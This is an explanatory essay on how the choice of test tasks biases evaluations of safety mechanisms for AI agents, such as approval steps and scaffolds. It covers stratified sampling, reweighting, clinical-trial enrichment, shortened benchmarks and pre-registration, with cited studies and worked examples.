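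Logs are also incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a program that turns a software project's accepted changes into test tasks. The tasks come from real work, but they favour code with good tests and leave out abandoned work and many emergencies. An office log probably has a similar gap, because staff who find that the agent handles refunds badly will stop asking it for refunds. Removing confidential details from a request to protect privacy may also remove what made the request hard.

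Experimenters can get enough rare tasks by sorting the log by type and drawing a fixed number at random from each. Jarmak gives the example of testing an automatic grader on a stream of work in which 950 items per 1,000 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are clearly defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Drawing 40 of each type avoids this, but the sample no longer matches the stream's proportions, so experimenters have to reweight any overall figure.

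Using a whole public benchmark prevents experimenters from dropping inconvenient tasks without reporting it, although they still choose the benchmark. If running the whole set is too expensive, they need a rule for choosing part of it. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such rules on ten agent benchmarks. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of an agent's success rate, but grouping tasks by attributes such as software project and description length, then taking tasks from each group in turn, often gave a closer estimate. When a fifth of the tasks were chosen, this method had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks.

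Asgari and colleagues also tested rules meant to find failures quickly. When a language model picked the tasks that looked hardest, one agent failed 53.0% of the selected tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.4% of a random selection. Selecting tasks this way is useful for debugging, but a reviewing agent that corrects one failure in five would show a benefit of 10.6 percentage points on the hard-looking tasks and 5.5 on the random ones.

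Held-out tasks are those the developers never used while building the mechanism. Jarmak advises setting them aside before the first change to the system and recording every run, because developers can adapt a system to a test even if they see only its subgroup scores. Reddy and colleagues needed such a set for their airline gates, which they had selected and tested on the same 50 tasks.

A long series of experiments can use up the supply of held-out tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a series on coding agents that used 479 of the 579 valid tasks. The other 100 came from only six software projects, including 68 from a single project. Tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together, so these 100 could not support another full test.

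Experimenters should also include routine tasks on which the mechanism should do nothing, because these reveal false blocks. Showing that false blocks are rare takes many such tasks. If an approval step stops none of 30 routine requests, its true false-block rate could still be nearly 10%. If it stops none of 300, a rate much above 1% is unlikely.

### Adding up results by type

With results for each type of task, the overall benefit is

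overall benefit = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

where d₁ is the average task effect for the first type, p₁ is that type's share of the target tasks, and so on. Suppose the office engineers draw 60 requests from each of three types and measure how often the agent completes a request without a violation. They can't test payments, because they have no safe copy of the payment system.

| Type of request | Share of real requests | Requests tested | Success without the step | Success with it | Effect (points) |
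|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine corrections | 70% | 60 | 97% | 96% | −1 |
| Emails to outsiders | 18% | 60 | 90% | 94% | +4 |
| Cancellations | 10% | 60 | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| Payments | 2% | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The plain average over the 180 requests is a gain of 7.7 points. If the step has no effect on payments, weighting by the real shares gives a gain of about 2 points (−0.7 + 0.7 + 2.0).

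That last condition is a guess. Payments make up only 2% of requests, but the effect on them could in principle be anything from −100 to +100 points, so they could move the total by up to 2 points either way. The overall benefit could therefore be anywhere from about zero to about 4 points. Reweighting can't narrow this range, because there are no payment results to weight. The engineers could estimate the effect on payments by assuming that payments behave like cancellations, but the experiment didn't test that assumption.

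The variance of the overall figure is the sum of p²s²/n over the types, where n is the number of tasks of that type and s is the standard deviation of their measured effects. If s is 12 points for routine corrections, 20 for emails and 35 for cancellations, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the 95% interval for the overall benefit runs from about −0.5 to +4.5, before allowing for payments. Routine corrections account for about three quarters of the variance because they are so common. Sampling the types equally works well for finding where the step helps, but engineers who mainly want the overall figure would estimate it more precisely by testing more routine corrections.

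Reweighting corrects only the proportions of the task types. If the engineers had picked the 60 cancellations most likely to tempt the agent, the 20-point effect would be too high for ordinary cancellations, and the weighted total would be too high as well. Reweighting also can't correct for human supervisors whose attention depends on how often they see a problem.

### Tasks on which the mechanism does something

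Jarmak argues for choosing tasks that separate the arms. One candidate task in Jarmak's benchmark for coding agents ran for 41 turns without a single call to the tool under test. The task had passed every check Jarmak could make without running it, but Jarmak removed it from the comparison because both arms had in effect received the same treatment. Removing a task this way requires a rule that depends only on whether the agent used the tool, and the experimenters must declare that rule before they look at the outcomes.

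Two studies by Jarmak's team suggest how much the choice of tasks can matter. Both tested whether a retrieval tool helps a coding agent. The agent with the tool came out slightly ahead in one study and behind in the other. The studies selected their tasks differently and also had different rules about whether the agent must use the tool, so we can't tell which difference changed the result. Jarmak offers them only as an illustration.

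Removing tasks on which the tool went unused makes sense if the question is whether the tool helps when an agent uses it. A company deciding whether to install an approval step also needs to know how much the step helps across all requests. In a simpler version of the office example, the step intervenes on 12% of requests and raises the success rate on those from 50% to 75%. On all other requests, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with or without the step. The benefit is 25 percentage points where the step intervenes and 0.12 × 25 = 3 points overall, from 85.2% to 88.2%. Both figures are correct, and a reader needs the intervention rate to convert one to the other.

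The 3-point figure assumes that the step has no effect on tasks where it doesn't engage, which may be false. An agent that knows a person will review its actions might become more cautious, or the extra instructions might distract it. Nabi and colleagues found that even a neutral sentence changed how often a coding agent succeeded. It is therefore safer to keep the tasks where the step doesn't engage and report them as a separate group, which Jarmak also allows. A difference between the arms on those tasks would reveal such an effect.

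To measure the 25-point benefit, the experimenters need to know which baseline runs to compare with the runs in which the step intervenes. The agent succeeds in 75% of the runs with an intervention and in 85.2% of all baseline runs, so comparing these two rates would make the step appear harmful. That comparison is misleading because the runs with an intervention are on difficult requests, while the baseline runs are on all requests.

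The experimenters can avoid this by logging engagement in the baseline arm. The approval step's software records when it would have intervened, without stopping the agent or telling it anything. The agent succeeds in 50% of the baseline runs where the software would have intervened, so using those runs in the comparison gives the correct 25 points.

This works only if the step doesn't change what the agent does before the first intervention. Experimenters can partly check this from the log. If the software would have intervened in 12% of baseline runs but intervenes in only 8% of runs with the step switched on, the agent is probably avoiding risky actions, and the two groups of runs no longer match. The experimenters should then rely on the comparison over all runs. Silent logging is also of little use for an optional tool like Jarmak's, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have.

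### Enrichment in clinical trials

Medical researchers often select patients in whom a drug's effect will be easier to detect, and they do so openly. Trials of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, for example, recruited women whose tumours made too much HER2, the protein the drug attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this *enrichment* and published guidance on it in 2019. It covers choosing patients whose results will vary less, patients likely to suffer the event the drug is meant to prevent, and patients likely to respond to the drug. Choosing office requests that tempt the agent to break policy is like recruiting patients at high risk. Choosing requests where the approval step is likely to intervene is closer to recruiting likely responders.

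Experimenters can detect an effect with fewer requests if they test only those where the mechanisms are likely to differ. An effect of 25 points on 12% of requests, with no effect on the rest, averages 3 points across all requests. If results vary equally on every request, detecting the 3-point effect takes about 70 times as many requests, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

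Under the guidance, researchers choose patients by a characteristic they can identify before the comparison begins. A doctor can then test a patient's tumour for that characteristic and know whether the trial's result applies. The drug's labelling should not claim more than the trial supports. The guidance also discusses how much researchers should learn about patients without the characteristic, who might benefit too or only suffer the side effects.

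A company can limit the approval step to cancellations, but it can't limit it to the requests that will turn out to need it, because nobody knows whether the step will intervene until a run is under way. Experimenters who want to enrich a task set should therefore select tasks by something visible in the request itself. They can use pilot runs to find out which types of request the step affects, and then test the step on new requests of those types.

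### Shortened benchmarks

Some researchers shrink benchmarks to save money, but their methods suit a different purpose. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks with a past success rate of 30% to 70%. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. If agents solve a task with probability p, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half.

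The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, and the correlation between the shortened and full benchmarks' rankings averaged 0.94. Subsets predicted scores less well than rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the share of the variation in agents' full scores that a subset could predict fell from 90% in the easiest test to 54% in the hardest. Ndzomga therefore advises reporting rankings from a shortened benchmark, not raw scores. The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and only four of the 65 scientific programming tasks in SciCode qualified.

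The choice of tasks can reverse the measured effect of a mechanism even when it leaves the ranking of agents unchanged. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks, 30 medium ones and 20 hard ones. An approval step lowers success by 6 points on the easy tasks through false blocks, raises it by 5 points on the medium ones and makes no difference on the hard ones. The step then lowers success by 1.5 points over the full benchmark but raises it by 5 points if only the medium tasks are used. An agent that solves 60% of the full benchmark would probably still beat one that solves 40% if both were tested on the medium tasks alone.

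Choosing tasks by past success rates is a problem because those rates come from agents without the mechanism. Tasks that nearly every agent completes are useful for finding false blocks, and tasks that they all fail may include some that a reviewer could rescue. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of why agents fail, used 34 coding tasks that an agent could at least partly solve, explaining that unsolvable tasks would reveal little about an agent's design. That rule is clear and has a sensible purpose, but it would remove some of the most important tasks from a test of a mechanism meant to rescue failed runs.

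Nguyen's results suggest how much filtering tasks could magnify an effect. Over 128 tasks with four runs each, a modified agent succeeded in 21 more runs than the baseline, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. When run eight times on each task, the baseline never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. If the whole gain had come from the other 35 tasks, an experiment on those alone would have shown a gain of 15 percentage points.

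Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Speedrun*, used a more elaborate method to shorten benchmarks for computer-use agents. They kept 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks, chosen so that the pattern of agents' successes resembled the pattern on the full benchmark. This is meant to preserve agents' scores as well as their order. But two tasks that agents complete equally often can differ in whether they contain anything an approval step would stop. To shorten a benchmark for testing approval steps, researchers would first need results for every task with and without such a step, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

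### Fixing the list before seeing the results

Nguyen also measured what happens if experimenters choose tasks after seeing the outcomes. To accept a change to an agent, Nguyen required a gain of at least 3.45 points, statistical significance and several other conditions. In simulations where the change had no effect, it passed at most 1.9% of the time on a set of 72 tasks and 0.5% on a set of 200. When the simulated experimenters dropped the worst tasks after seeing the results, a change with no effect passed 32% of the time on the smaller set and 41% on the larger one, so having more tasks gave no protection.

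Pre-registering the task list prevents researchers from choosing tasks after seeing the results. A useful record contains the pool of candidate tasks, the eligibility rule, the random seed for the draw, the resulting list, and a rule for replacing broken tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) publishes the names of its 50 selected tasks, which lets other researchers rerun them. Such a list is most useful when published with the rule that produced it.

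Nguyen's own project shows how hard it is to follow such a rule throughout. AI agents built the software and ran the experiments, and a human owner approved machine time and releases. Most tasks had to pass a check in which the known solution succeeded and an empty answer failed, and Nguyen fixed the task sets for the main tests before seeing any results on them. But Nguyen acknowledges that nobody recorded how the team picked eight tasks for an early comparison. The baseline succeeded in 44% of its runs on those tasks, about twice its usual rate. The team chose another 24 tasks with earlier results in view. An agent that had solved 17 of them solved only 14 when it ran again on different hardware, and Nguyen says a fall is expected when tasks are chosen this way.

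Nguyen calculated the selection effect of picking the best agent, not of picking tasks. Three times, the team ran several modified agents on a set of 48 tasks and picked the one with the most successes. The three chosen agents led the baseline by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points. On new tasks they differed from the baseline by −0.35, −0.39 and +4.1 points, and none met Nguyen's conditions. Nguyen estimated from the variation between repeated runs that, if no agent were better than the baseline, the best of five would still lead it by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. Nguyen did this calculation after the results were known and offers it as a guide for planning.

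The same reasoning applies to picking task sets. If a team tried a useless mechanism on five sets as noisy as Nguyen's, rerunning both arms each time, the most favourable set would show a gain of about 3.4 points on average. This is larger than 2.4 because the baseline's score also varies by chance between sets.

Gringras (2026) pre-registered the benchmarks and predictions for *Safety Under Scaffolding* on the Open Science Framework, a public registry where readers can check the dates. The study compared direct use of a model with three *scaffolds*, the software around a model that breaks up its work or passes it between several copies. It covered six models and four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored answers in total.

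An earlier post on the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reports that three of five directional predictions failed. Gringras expected a scaffold with several cooperating agents to make models refuse more harmless requests, but they refused fewer. Gringras also expected scores on a benchmark of common misconceptions to stay the same, but they fell sharply under *map-reduce*, a scaffold that divides a question among separate calls to the model. The third failed prediction was that harm would grow smoothly with the complexity of the scaffold. Without the registration, Gringras could easily have presented these surprises as expected findings.

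A registered list can still contain the wrong tasks. Gringras registered questions meant to test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and later realised that they didn't test a safety property. Gringras then added a different sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration and kept the original questions as a control. Readers can judge the change for themselves, which they couldn't do if Gringras had dropped the original questions without saying so.

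The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in Gringras's outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5%. These figures don't measure task selection bias, because benchmarks differ in their average scores and would still explain much of the variation if every scaffold had the same effect on all of them.

The map-reduce result is more relevant. The scaffold lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 points over the four benchmarks, partly because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. A mix with more open-ended questions would probably have shown a smaller loss. Gringras also planned to repeat the analysis under 18 combinations of choices about benchmarks, models and unreadable answers. This can show whether a result depends on one of the four benchmarks, but not how it would change on a fifth benchmark.

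### An example of a task report

For the office experiment with three types of request, a short report could look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 5,000 requests that staff sent to the agent from April to June |
| Eligibility rule | The test system can restore the mailbox and database to their state before the request. This rules out all 100 payment requests. |
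| Selection | 60 requests drawn at random from each of three types. The team registered the seed and the list before the first run. |
| Who chose, and what they had seen | An engineer who did not build the approval step. She had read its policy and watched 20 pilot runs on other requests. |
| Exclusions | Six requests with missing attachments (four emails, two cancellations). The next requests in the random order replaced them before any run. |
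| Runs | Five per request in each arm, 900 per arm. Seven runs timed out with the step and two without it. All nine count as failures. |
| Engagement with the step | 6 of 300 routine runs, 75 of 300 email runs, 240 of 300 cancellation runs |
| Silent log in the baseline | 6, 78 and 243 runs |
| Effect by type (95% interval) | Routine −1 point (−4 to +2), emails +4 (−1 to +9), cancellations +20 (+11 to +29) |
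| Reweighted effect | +2.0 points (−0.5 to +4.5) if payments are unaffected. Payments could move this by up to 2 points either way. |
| Claim allowed | With this model, the step raised success on cancellations like those logged from April to June. The results do not establish an overall benefit, and the team did not test payments. |

The entry on what the engineer had seen matters because someone who has seen the approval step perform poorly on long emails may avoid choosing tasks that include them without meaning to.

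Reporting the effects by type also makes the experiment useful to other companies. If another company's requests are 50% routine, 10% emails and 40% cancellations, it can reweight the results and expect a gain of about 8 points. This assumes that its requests of each type resemble those in the test and that it uses the same model.

### What disclosure cannot repair

A reader can correct for a disclosed choice only if the experiment contains the missing information. The report above discloses that it leaves out payments, but the effect on payments is still unknown. If the engineers had chosen the cancellations by hand and admitted it, readers would know that the 20-point effect was suspect, but they couldn't calculate the right figure. Disclosure also doesn't make a comparison fair if staff decided which requests went through the approval step.

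Pre-registration has a similar limit. A team could privately try a mechanism on several task sets and then register the task set that suits it best. Even if the team accurately reported everything it did after registering, the tasks would still favour the mechanism. The team can prevent this by having an outsider draw the tasks from a pool the team has never used.

Disclosure also doesn't undo the earlier use of a test set. Nguyen's third modified agent had the only promising result, but the team built it after seeing how an earlier agent had performed on the same 128 tasks. Nguyen stated this before the test and concluded afterwards that any further test of the agent would need tasks that no experiment had used.
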